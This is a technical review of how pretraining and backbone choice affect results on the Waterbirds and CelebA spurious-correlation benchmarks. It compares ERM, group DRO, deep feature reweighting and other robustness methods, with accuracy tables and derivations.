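# How pretraining and backbone choice affect results on spurious-correlation benchmarks

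## What the benchmarks measure and how a model is built for them

A spurious correlation is a link in a classifier's training data between a label and a cue that is not part of what the label means. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives examples. Most pictures labelled "tench", a freshwater fish, in one large image collection show a fisherman holding the fish, and networks for recognising pneumonia have relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals leave in their X-ray scans. A network that relies on such a cue does well on test images that resemble its training images and badly on images where the cue suggests the wrong label. The cue is called the spurious feature, and what the label describes (the fish, the lung) is the core feature.

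Waterbirds and CelebA hair colour are the usual image datasets for studying spurious correlations. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the misleading cue is the background. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity is blond, and the misleading cue is gender. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still lists both among "widely used benchmarks", along with a dataset of coloured digits and one of online comments. Researchers use them to compare robustness methods, training procedures meant to make a network depend less on the cue. But almost all of these methods start from a network already trained on another, larger dataset, and that starting point also affects the score.

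### The two datasets

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in the CUB dataset and pasting them onto scenes from the Places dataset. Water backgrounds show an ocean or lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labelled as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background. For CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits labelled with many attributes, they used blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious attribute.

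The label and the spurious attribute together split each dataset into four groups. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) gives the count for each group.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% | 467 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 4% | 466 |
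| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 1% | 133 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% | 133 |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44% | 8,535 |
| CelebA | non-blond man | 66,874 | 41% | 8,276 |
| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 14% | 2,874 |
| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 1% | 182 |

(The text of Kirichenko and colleagues has the same Waterbirds numbers against the wrong group names, which would make waterbirds on water the largest group.)

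Worst-group accuracy is the test accuracy on whichever group comes out lowest. In-distribution accuracy is the mean over groups, weighted by their shares of the training data. With $a_g$ for the test accuracy on group $g$, $n_g$ for the number of training images in it and $n$ for the size of the training set:

$$\text{in-distribution accuracy}=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,a_g \qquad\qquad \text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_g a_g$$

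The weighting matters on Waterbirds because Sagawa and colleagues balanced its validation and test sets. Half the birds in each class appear on land and half on water, so that the rare groups have enough images for a usable estimate.

A classifier that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" on water and "landbird" on land would correctly label all 3,498 landbirds on land and all 1,057 waterbirds on water in the training set. That is 4,555 of 4,795 images, for an in-distribution accuracy of 95.0%. It would mislabel all of the remaining 240, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Its plain average accuracy over the balanced test set would be 50%.

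The same rule fails on CelebA. A classifier that labelled every woman blond and every man non-blond would be right on only 55% of the training images, because three-quarters of the women are not blond. The most accurate rule based on gender alone labels everyone non-blond, which is right for 85% of the images but wrong for every blond person. Gender affects how likely someone is to be blond, but blond people are a minority of both genders (24% of the women and 2% of the men). A poor score on blond men can therefore come from the scarcity of blond examples as well as from the gender cue.

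The CelebA score is also less precise than the size of the dataset suggests. The test set holds 19,962 portraits, but *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports only 180 blond men among them, so a single portrait moves that group's accuracy by more than half a point. For their best models, Sagawa and colleagues put the standard deviation from test sampling at 2.3 points on CelebA and 1.1 on Waterbirds, which means a one-point lead on CelebA is well within the noise. Some of the labels in Waterbirds are wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a "Corrected Waterbirds" with repaired labels.

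### From a pretrained backbone to a classifier

Models for these benchmarks normally start with a backbone, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Backbones differ in their architecture and in their pretraining, which is earlier training on another dataset. The usual choice is a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, pretrained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. It produces 2,048 features per image, and a final linear layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those features.

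The researcher replaces the last layer from ImageNet pretraining with a new two-class layer and fine-tunes, which means training the whole network further on the benchmark's images. In their standard runs, Sagawa and colleagues made 300 passes through Waterbirds and 50 through CelebA.

Researchers mostly choose the backbone out of habit. In 2022 Izmailov and colleagues found that almost all papers on the two datasets used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and that has changed little. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) adopts a pretrained ResNet-50 "following prior work", and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses the ImageNet version for both datasets. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* also cites common use as its reason, though it tests a different architecture, a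 vision transformer, on Waterbirds as well. The habit does make methods easier to compare, because they all start from the same network.

A fine-tuning run produces a different model after every pass through the training data, and each choice of learning rate or penalty produces another series of models, so researchers then have to select one. The usual rule, followed by Sagawa and colleagues in 2019 and by *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, is to keep the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. This requires group labels for the validation images, even when the training procedure uses none. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, cite earlier work in which selecting by average validation accuracy instead, without group labels, lowered worst-group test accuracy by over 20%.

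The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, which is unusually many and more than twice the number in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues chose this split to compare methods under stable settings, and they warned that tuning would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

### ERM and group DRO

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the network parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss $\ell$ over the $n$ training examples, where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ its label:

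$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

The 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of that average, so a model can do badly on them with almost no effect on it. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 this way with default settings, it reached 97.3% in-distribution accuracy on Waterbirds and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

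Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces the average with a maximum over groups:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

The expectation is the mean loss over the training examples of group $g$. The term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ allows for overfitting, which is worse in small groups, and researchers tune the constant $C$ on validation data. With $C=2$, the value that did best on Waterbirds, the term adds 0.27 to the loss of waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of landbirds on land, so training must lower the small group's loss further before another group becomes the worst. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each update by the weight of the example's group, so it needs a group label on every training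 image.

Minimizing the maximum group loss does not by itself help a large network much. A ResNet-50 that trains for long enough fits every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and once all the training losses are near zero, there is no worst group left to improve. With default settings, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA, the same as ERM, and 76.9% on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues then raised the penalty on large weights by several orders of magnitude so that no model could fit the training data perfectly. With this penalty, ERM did poorly on the rare groups (21.3% on Waterbirds, 37.8% on CelebA), while group DRO reached 84.6% and 86.7%. Adding the $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ term raised group DRO's accuracies to 90.5% and 87.8%.

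These runs also show how much the ERM baseline can vary. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report ERM results from 6.7%, after a single pass through the data, to 63.7%, after a search over settings. Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9%. All of these results use an ImageNet ResNet-50, so the size of an "improvement over ERM" depends a good deal on which ERM result is the baseline.

### Deep feature reweighting

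Deep feature reweighting, or DFR, keeps the features as they are and retrains only the last layer. The argument for it is based on an experiment in which Kirichenko and colleagues trained an ERM model on their own version of Waterbirds, with the usual 95% correlation. The model's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a model trained only on grey backgrounds. So the network had learned to recognise the birds. They also found that the model's output for a full image is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. The last layer adds up evidence from both, and the error comes from the weight it gives to the background.

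The procedure, in the version they recommend, runs as follows.

1. Fine-tune the network with ERM on the ordinary training set and discard its last layer.
2. Run the validation images through the backbone, store their features, and rescale each feature to mean zero and standard deviation one.
3. Draw a group-balanced subset. Keep all images of the smallest group and pick the same number at random from each of the others. That gives 532 images on Waterbirds and 728 on CelebA.
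4. Fit a logistic regression to the subset with an L1 penalty, that is, find the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimize $\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top z_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $z_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$ and $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for its class.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are ten fits on ten random subsets, and average their weights. The average is the new last layer.

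The penalty strength, $\lambda$, is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fit on half of the validation set, choose among seven values by worst-group accuracy on the other half, and refit on the whole set. The L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps when there are 2,048 features and only about 500 images. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging matters more on CelebA, where a single fit gave 85% and the average of three fits gave 88.6%.

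DFR needs group labels only for the validation images, but it both tunes and fits on those images. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that most other methods with access to the same labels only use them for tuning. Fitting on the validation set is an advantage on Waterbirds, where that set contains 133 waterbirds on land. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced subset from the training set instead, DFR dropped to 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. They attribute the drop to the backbone having already fitted the training images, which makes the features of those images differ from the features of new images in the same group.

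DFR can also be used to compare the features of different backbones. Each backbone gets a new last layer, trained by the same recipe on the same balanced data, so differences in worst-group accuracy have to come mainly from the features. Izmailov and colleagues use DFR this way to measure how well a linear classifier can recover the core feature. I think it is a good measure but an imperfect one, because it misses information that a linear layer cannot extract and its results depend on preprocessing. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) finds that whitening the features, which removes the correlations between them, raises DFR's accuracy on Waterbirds, averaged equally over groups.

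A published score, such as 90% on Waterbirds, depends on both the method and the backbone, and doesn't by itself show how much each contributed. Let $A(b,m)$ be the worst-group accuracy of method $m$ on backbone $b$. A table of ten methods on one ResNet-50 gives ten values of $A$ with $b$ held fixed. These values can be used to rank the methods on that backbone if the tuning and group labels were comparable, but they don't show whether the ranking would hold on another backbone or how much ERM would have gained from a better starting network.

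## Waterbirds and CelebA with and without pretrained weights

In a small experiment alongside their work on DFR, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on the benchmark with ERM, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. They then either kept each network's last layer or replaced it using DFR.

| Dataset | Initial weights | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | In-distribution, ERM | In-distribution, DFR |
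|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | random | 6.9% | 53.9% | 88.0% | 62.6% |
| Waterbirds | ImageNet | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | random | 39.8% | 85.0% | 95.7% | 87.6% |
| CelebA | ImageNet | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 89.6% |

(Elsewhere in the same paper the last figure is 91.3%.)

On Waterbirds, ERM with ImageNet weights beats DFR from scratch by 21 points. On CelebA, DFR from scratch beats ERM with ImageNet weights by 38. Someone who could have only one of the two would want pretraining for Waterbirds and DFR for CelebA. Subtracting one cell from another gives the size of each gain in worst-group accuracy:

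| Gain, in points | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, under ERM | 68.0 | 7.1 |
| Pretraining, under DFR | 39.0 | 3.3 |
| DFR, from random weights | 47.0 | 45.2 |
| DFR, from ImageNet weights | 18.0 | 41.4 |

The gains from pretraining and DFR overlap on Waterbirds, where each is 29 points smaller when the other is already in place. Together they add 86 points, and pretraining's share depends on which change comes first. Averaged over the two orders, pretraining contributes 53.5 points and DFR 32.5. On CelebA, the order hardly matters, and pretraining contributes 5.2 of the 48.5 points and DFR 43.3.

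On CelebA, the gains from pretraining are also not much larger than the variation between runs. DFR gains 3.3 points, but its standard deviation between runs is 1.1 points with ImageNet weights and 2.1 from scratch, so the gain could be partly chance. When Kirichenko and colleagues took DFR's balanced subset from the training set instead of the validation set, the network trained from scratch scored higher, at 83.4% against 80.7%. ERM's in-distribution accuracy is also slightly higher from scratch.

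Izmailov and colleagues made a similar comparison with more kinds of pretraining. They started a ResNet-50 from random weights, from supervised ImageNet training, and from three methods that train on ImageNet photographs without labels (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins). Random weights were not competitive on Waterbirds, but the gap was much smaller on CelebA. Supervised pretraining did best on both datasets, and the label-free methods came close. Pretraining can therefore help on Waterbirds without ImageNet's bird labels, although all four pretrained networks were trained on ImageNet's bird photographs.

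### What a network learns from Waterbirds alone

On Waterbirds, predicting from the background alone gives an in-distribution accuracy of 95.0%, and calling every image a landbird gives 76.8%. ERM from scratch reaches 88.0%, so the network has not learned the background as well as it could, and it could reach this score without recognising any birds.

ERM's last layer might be ignoring useful bird features. DFR can test for this because only features of the bird help on its balanced data. On the Waterbirds network trained from scratch, DFR reaches 53.9% accuracy on the worst group, about 47 points above ERM. Random guessing would get 50% on every group, which is already about 43 points above ERM. On CelebA, DFR from scratch is 35 points above random guessing.

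Bad training settings could produce the same pattern, since a learning rate that suits fine-tuning may not suit random weights. But other researchers got similar numbers with their own code. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang et al., 2023) reports worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds between 10.3% and 23.5% for three variants of ERM from scratch, and 50.8% for DFR.

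Kirichenko and colleagues also trained all layers of a ResNet-50 from random weights on only the 532 group-balanced validation images, in which the background does not predict the class. Worst-group accuracy was 35.6%. A network that cannot tell the classes apart will score below 50% on some group if it predicts one class more often than the other.

Fine-tuning from ImageNet weights on the same kind of balanced set gave 89.3%, which is 54 points higher. Neither training set contained the spurious correlation, though the two runs may have used different settings. Pretraining therefore seems to raise Waterbirds scores mostly by helping the model recognise birds, which it must do before a method's ability to suppress the background matters.

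A pretrained network, by contrast, can do well on Waterbirds without learning much from its training data. Kirichenko and colleagues removed both rare groups from the backbone's training data, so the network could fit that data using the background alone. ERM with ImageNet weights then fell to 31.9% worst-group accuracy, but retraining only the last layer on balanced data (DFR) raised this to 89.9%. The bird features therefore probably came from ImageNet. DFR reaches 88.7% even on frozen features from a network never trained on Waterbirds.

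Pretraining also makes the bird about as easy to use as the background. Kirichenko and colleagues swapped the task, making the background the label and the bird the misleading cue. An ERM network with ImageNet weights reached 77.4% worst-group accuracy, close to the 73.8% for the ordinary task on their version of the data. In both tasks the network relied too much on the misleading cue, whether that was the bird or the background, so a general preference for backgrounds does not explain the errors.

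### Why CelebA needs pretraining less

Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to their size. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, which they consider too few to learn useful features from scratch. CelebA has 162,770, about 34 times as many.

Dataset size must be part of the answer, but their results show that it cannot be the only factor. They repeated the training with CelebA's 728 balanced validation images. From random weights, the ResNet-50 reached 77.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 35.6% on Waterbirds with 532 images. Starting from ImageNet weights raised the CelebA figure only to 84.4%. A few hundred images are therefore enough to learn a fair amount about blond hair but not about waterbirds.

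The likely reason is that hair colour is an easier label, since it is largely a matter of colour and hair takes up a good part of a portrait. The species in the waterbird class differ a lot in shape and colour, and Izmailov and colleagues point out that the bird fills only a small part of each image. They also found random weights uncompetitive on a dataset of satellite photographs with 62 types of building and land use, so training from scratch falls short on at least one image benchmark besides Waterbirds. How well it works depends on how many images there are for a label of a given difficulty.

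The strength of the spurious correlation also affects how fast a network learns the core feature. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studied this with artificial data in which the core feature and the spurious feature each take the value $+1$ or $-1$ and agree in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples.

1. The spurious feature is simpler, so one part of the network learns it first. The best this part can do is to give probability $\lambda$ to the class that the spurious feature indicates.
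2. With the usual logistic loss, an example changes the network's weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. This is $1-\lambda$ when the two features agree and $\lambda$ when they disagree.
3. The average over all examples is $\lambda(1-\lambda)+(1-\lambda)\lambda = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)$. With no spurious correlation ($\lambda = 1/2$) it would be $1/2$.
4. Learning the spurious feature therefore multiplies the remaining signal for the core feature by $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$.

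At a correlation of 95%, the factor is 0.19, so the rest of the network learns the core feature from about a fifth of the usual signal. The factor falls to 0.02 at 99.5% and to zero at 100%. In the paper's experiments with unlimited fresh data, a small network eventually learned the core feature, even at 99%. With a limited dataset, the delay led to worse results. So a strong cue is especially harmful in a small dataset, where the network can fit the training images before it learns the core feature.

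The derivation assumes equally common classes, but the same average can be worked out for real group counts. Let $q_s$ be the share of training images with value $s$ of the spurious feature, $p_s$ the share of waterbirds (or blond people) among them, and $p$ their share in the whole training set. The fraction of the error signal that remains once the network knows the spurious feature, compared with knowing only how common each class is, is

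$$r=\frac{\sum_s q_s\,2p_s(1-p_s)}{2p(1-p)}$$

For Waterbirds $r$ is 0.25, so knowing the background removes three-quarters of the average error, and a network has little left to gain from learning about birds. For CelebA $r$ is 0.91, so knowing the person's gender removes less than a tenth of the error, and a network still has to learn about hair to do well. $r$ is only a rough guide, because a real network learns both features at once and the formula leaves out how hard each one is to learn. But it agrees with the in-distribution scores. ERM from scratch reaches 95.7% on CelebA, almost 11 points above the best rule based on gender alone, while on Waterbirds it is 7 points below the rule based on the background.

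### Small networks on digits and dominoes

The CelebA results suggest that DFR does not depend on pretraining when a network can learn the core feature from the benchmark. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly on two artificial problems, using small networks with random initial weights.

ColorMNIST consists of coloured handwritten digits grouped into five classes (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). Each class has its own colour, which appears in a set percentage of its training images. The rest take one of the other four colours at random. In the validation and test images, all five colours are equally likely for every class. The network has only three convolutional layers and trains for five epochs.

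| Training images in their class's colour | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| no link between colour and class | 94.5% | – |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

At a 95% correlation, the same as in Waterbirds, DFR adds 51 points and comes within three points of a network trained on data with no link between colour and class. At 99.5%, ERM gets every image wrong in at least one group, but a new last layer classifies 80.4% of the worst group correctly, compared with 20% for guessing among five classes. So the large gap between ERM and DFR on this task does not come from pretraining.

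The result at 100% is harder to interpret. Colour predicts the label in every training image, so the network can reach a perfect training score without using shape. It may have learned the digits anyway, or its features may happen to carry some shape information that a linear layer can use. Kirichenko and colleagues address this with their other problem, Dominoes.

A Dominoes image has two halves. The top half always shows a 0 or a 1 and is the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label and comes in three versions of increasing difficulty: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, and a car or a truck. Kirichenko and colleagues train a ResNet-20, which is much smaller than a ResNet-50, on these images at correlations of 95%, 99% and 100%, then fit a linear classifier to its features on balanced images.

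At correlations of 95% and 99%, the linear classifier recovered the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone, in all three versions. With a perfect correlation, ERM scored zero on the worst group every time, and whether anything could be recovered depended on the version.

To see how much of this was incidental, they trained another network on the top digits only and fitted a linear classifier to its features in the same way. On the bottom images, the classifier's accuracy was 92.5% for the 7s and 9s, 92.1% for the clothes, and 61.4% for the cars and trucks, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The networks trained on both halves at 100% correlation did better on the digits (99%) but only matched these results on the clothes and the vehicles.

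A high score on the clothes at 100% correlation is therefore not evidence that the network learned about clothes, because features for telling a 0 from a 1 do equally well. With the vehicles, recovery failed. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that features are recoverable unless the correlation is perfect and the core feature is also much harder to learn than the spurious one. Waterbirds without its rare groups would seem to meet both conditions for a network that starts from random weights. DFR's 89.9% there depended on a network that already had bird features from ImageNet.

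That conclusion also depends on having enough training images. Waterbirds has too few for a model trained from scratch to learn the bird, so the bird is not recoverable even though the correlation between bird type and background is 95% rather than perfect.

### Comparing many methods from scratch

Pretraining could change whether DFR or another method looks best. Joshi and colleagues argue that it gets in the way of a fair comparison, because nobody can tell whether a pretrained network's better worst-group score comes from the robustness method or from giving more weight to a core feature that the network had already learned. To test this, they ran a range of methods on Waterbirds, both with pretrained weights and from scratch.

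The simplest methods in their comparison are class balancing and group balancing, which draw equal numbers of examples from each class or group at every training step. Three others try to infer the groups without group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network with ERM, finds the training images it gets wrong, and trains a second network on a dataset that repeats those images many times. Spare stops training the first network after a few passes through the data, clusters its outputs within each class, and treats the clusters as groups. EIIL looks for the division into groups that a first network is most sensitive to, then runs group DRO with those groups.

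Like DFR, SSA and Dispel use the validation set's group labels. SSA uses them to train a model that predicts group labels for the training set. Dispel retrains the last layer on features from balanced data mixed with features from other images of the same class. Of the three ERM variants, the table shows the one with the highest score with pretrained weights, and it shows the better of the two group-balancing variants.

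| Method | Source of group labels for training | Worst group, pretrained | Worst group, from scratch | Average, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispel | validation set | 92.7% | 51.9% | 65.2% |
| Spare | none | 91.6% | 50.6% | 59.5% |
| DFR | validation set | 90.6% | 50.8% | 63.8% |
| Group balancing | training set | 88.1% | 50.6% | 64.3% |
| Group DRO | training set | 85.7% | 50.7% | 65.1% |
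| SSA | validation set | 85.1% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| EIIL | none | 83.5% | 45.5% | 51.1% |
| JTT | none | 83.1% | 15.7% | 85.7% |
| ERM | none | 80.1% | 23.5% | 82.2% |
| Class balancing | none | 71.7% | 28.4% | 77.4% |

The methods rank in a similar order with and without pretrained weights. The rank correlation between the two worst-group columns is 0.88, where 1 would mean the same order. But this agreement comes mostly from the gap between the top seven methods and the bottom three. With pretrained weights, the best five methods span seven points. From scratch, the same five all score between 50.6% and 51.9%, with standard deviations of around one point, so the differences are too small to rank them reliably.

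They are also all at chance level. These methods' average accuracies, 59.5% to 65.2%, are lower than the 76.8% you would get by labeling every image a landbird. The methods stopped the network from relying on the background, but the network had learned nothing about birds to use instead. ERM, class balancing and JTT left it using the background, which is why they score higher on average and much lower on the worst group. A ranking of methods trained from scratch on Waterbirds can separate those that suppress the background from those that don't, but it can't show which of them help a network learn the core feature.

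JTT is the only method whose ranking clearly changes. It scores 11 points above class balancing with pretrained weights and 13 points below it when trained from scratch. Qiu and colleagues offer a possible explanation. JTT and similar methods assume that a network learns the spurious feature first, so that its early mistakes are mostly images from the rare groups. If the network learns the spurious and core features together, its mistakes don't reliably identify those groups. In their harder artificial datasets, the images that JTT and Spare selected had less than 50% overlap with the true rare groups (images in both sets divided by images in either), and repeating those images in training did not raise worst-group accuracy.

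This does not fully explain the Waterbirds result. Spare also relies on an early network, and from scratch it does as well as methods that have the true group labels. So an early network trained from scratch apparently reveals the groups, and JTT may struggle because of how it uses that information. Joshi and colleagues do not isolate the cause.

The ranking of methods can change with the spurious feature as well as with the initial weights. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) built two versions of a dataset called SpuCoSun, one with a spurious feature that networks learn quickly and one with a feature they learn more slowly. With the slower feature, JTT dropped from 63.5% to 55.8% and Spare from 66.3% to 62.2%, while EIIL rose slightly from 64.4% to 65.9% and group balancing, which uses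 the true group labels, rose from 64.4% to 69.9%. Group balancing was therefore the best of these four methods with the slower feature, but tied for second with the faster one.

Joshi, Yang and colleagues are right that pretraining makes it hard to tell where a good Waterbirds score comes from, but removing it doesn't fix the benchmark, because no method learns the task without it. They also say that datasets such as Waterbirds and CelebA often need a pretrained network for satisfactory results. On CelebA, DFR reaches 85.0% from scratch, which contradicts this.

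CelebA would be a better dataset for ranking methods trained from scratch, because networks learn its core feature from random weights, but there appears to be no comparison of that breadth for it. The ablation by Kirichenko and colleagues covers only ERM and two versions of DFR, which draw their balanced subset from either the training set or the validation set. The three methods rank in the same order with and without pretraining, but the gap between the two versions of DFR shrinks from 7.6 points with pretraining to 1.6 without it.

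Evidence from other datasets is only partial. *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2024) varies the initial weights for a single method, LBC, on ImageNet-9, a set of nine broad classes from ImageNet with about 45,000 training images. LBC starts from an ERM network and uses it to detect spurious attributes. Its unbiased accuracy was 92.1% when that network had trained from scratch and 96.0% when it had started from ImageNet weights. When LBC skipped the ERM stage and started from random weights, it reached only 43.9%, because an untrained network gives unreliable information about which attributes are spurious. With this many images, pretraining added about four points, closer to its effect on CelebA than on Waterbirds. That gain may be inflated, since ImageNet-9 is a subset of ImageNet.

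SpuCoAnimals, which Joshi, Yang and colleagues propose as a more realistic alternative to Waterbirds, has the same problem. It uses ImageNet photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs, so a network with ImageNet weights may already have been trained on those images. Worst-group accuracy on it is still low. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) reports 8.3% for ERM, 36.7% for group DRO and 41.1% for group balancing, where guessing among the four classes would give 25%. The two methods that use group labels also lower average accuracy from 80% to about 50%. Another candidate is bFFHQ, a portrait dataset, but Joshi, Xue and colleagues consider it less useful for comparing methods because its validation set lacks some of the groups, which most methods need for tuning.

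Changing the size of a pretrained network seems to affect the ranking of methods less. In *Spawrious*, a 2023 benchmark of dogs against misleading backgrounds, the ranking on a ResNet-18 also held on a ResNet-50, except for one method that got worse. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so this doesn't show what would happen without pretraining.

Recent work doesn't always even compare methods on the same backbone. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) uses a vision transformer for its own method and copies competing methods' scores from their original papers where it can. The competitors include Group DRO and JTT, whose original Waterbirds and CelebA scores come from a ResNet-50. A lead over them could therefore come from the new method, the transformer or its pretraining, and on Waterbirds a difference in pretraining alone can affect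 the score more than the method does.

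## Whether group DRO learns better features than ordinary training

On a given backbone, a robustness method can raise worst-group accuracy by making the network learn better features of the bird or the hair, or by putting better weights on the features that ERM would have learned anyway. To separate the two, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 with several methods and measured each network before and after replacing its last layer using DFR. If a method still leads after the replacement, its advantage must come mostly from the features.

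The methods were ERM, class balancing, group balancing and group DRO. Only group DRO had its settings tuned for worst-group accuracy. Where a method's worst-group accuracy fell late in training, Izmailov and colleagues also report results with early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the highest worst-group validation accuracy instead of the last one. The table gives worst-group accuracies averaged over three runs.

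| Method | Waterbirds, own last layer | Waterbirds, DFR | CelebA, own last layer | CelebA, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9% | 91.1% | 44.0% | 89.4% |
| Class balancing | 65.4% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 88.3% |
| Class balancing, early stopping | 74.5% | 89.1% | 76.8% | 89.6% |
| Group balancing | 67.7% | 91.3% | 49.1% | 85.4% |
| Group balancing, early stopping | 77.4% | 90.7% | 83.7% | 89.8% |
| Group DRO | 68.5% | 88.2% | 66.3% | 90.4% |
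| Group DRO, early stopping | 90.7% | 89.9% | 90.6% | 91.1% |

With their own last layers, the networks' scores span 25 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA. When DFR retrains the last layers, the ranges shrink to 3 and 6 points. ERM is among the worst with the original last layers, but in the middle or near the top with DFR.

### Where group DRO's lead comes from

Write $W(e,h)$ for the worst-group accuracy of a last layer $h$ on features $e$, with $D$ for group DRO, $E$ for ERM and $h^*$ for the last layer that DFR fits. Group DRO's lead over ERM then splits into three parts:

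$$W(e_D,h_D)-W(e_E,h_E)=\underbrace{W(e_D,h_D)-W(e_D,h^*_D)}_{\text{group DRO's own last layer against DFR's}}+\underbrace{W(e_D,h^*_D)-W(e_E,h^*_E)}_{\text{features}}+\underbrace{W(e_E,h^*_E)-W(e_E,h_E)}_{\text{DFR's last layer against ERM's own}}$$

If group DRO had learned much better core features, the middle term would be large. The table gives this term for group DRO with early stopping, and also covers the satellite photographs on which Izmailov and colleagues ran the same comparison.

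| Points of worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | Satellite photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO's lead over ERM | 21.8 | 46.6 | 1.7 |
| Group DRO's own last layer against DFR's | 0.8 | −0.5 | −9.4 |
| Features | −1.2 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| DFR's last layer against ERM's own | 22.2 | 45.4 | 10.2 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, group DRO's lead over ERM comes almost entirely from ERM's poor last layer. Group DRO's last layer is already about as good as the one DFR fits. Izmailov and colleagues found the same across many group DRO runs, where DFR improved the bad runs but could not improve the best ones.

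According to an appendix of the paper, group DRO with early stopping typically keeps a small lead over ERM after DFR. It leads on CelebA and the satellite photographs, but ERM leads on Waterbirds. The 1.7-point lead on CelebA corresponds to about three of the 180 blond men in the test set, if blond men are still the worst group. Group DRO may learn slightly better features, but this advantage is at most a few percent of its lead before DFR.

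The satellite photographs are a weaker test because group DRO barely outperformed ordinary training on them. The groups are defined by world region alone, so the difficulty comes from some regions being rare in training rather than from a cue that points to the wrong class. DFR improves both methods by about ten points, probably in part because the validation and test photographs come from later years than the training photographs.

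Izmailov and colleagues also used chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the misleading cue is a chest drain, which treats it. They could not run group DRO because the training images have no group labels. Class balancing reached a worst-group AUC (a score for how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones) of 71.3, compared with 68.8 for ERM. After both models were given a new last layer, class balancing scored 72.5 and ERM 71.6.

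### Early stopping and weight decay

Without early stopping, group DRO is no better than ERM on Waterbirds. Early stopping raises group DRO's raw score by 22 points on Waterbirds and 24 on CelebA, but it raises the score after DFR by only 1.7 and 0.7 points. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that late in training a network may put more weight on the spurious feature while keeping the information about the core feature. With ERM, about five passes through the training data gave a nearly optimal DFR score on every dataset. That score stayed roughly constant with further training, even when the raw score fell.

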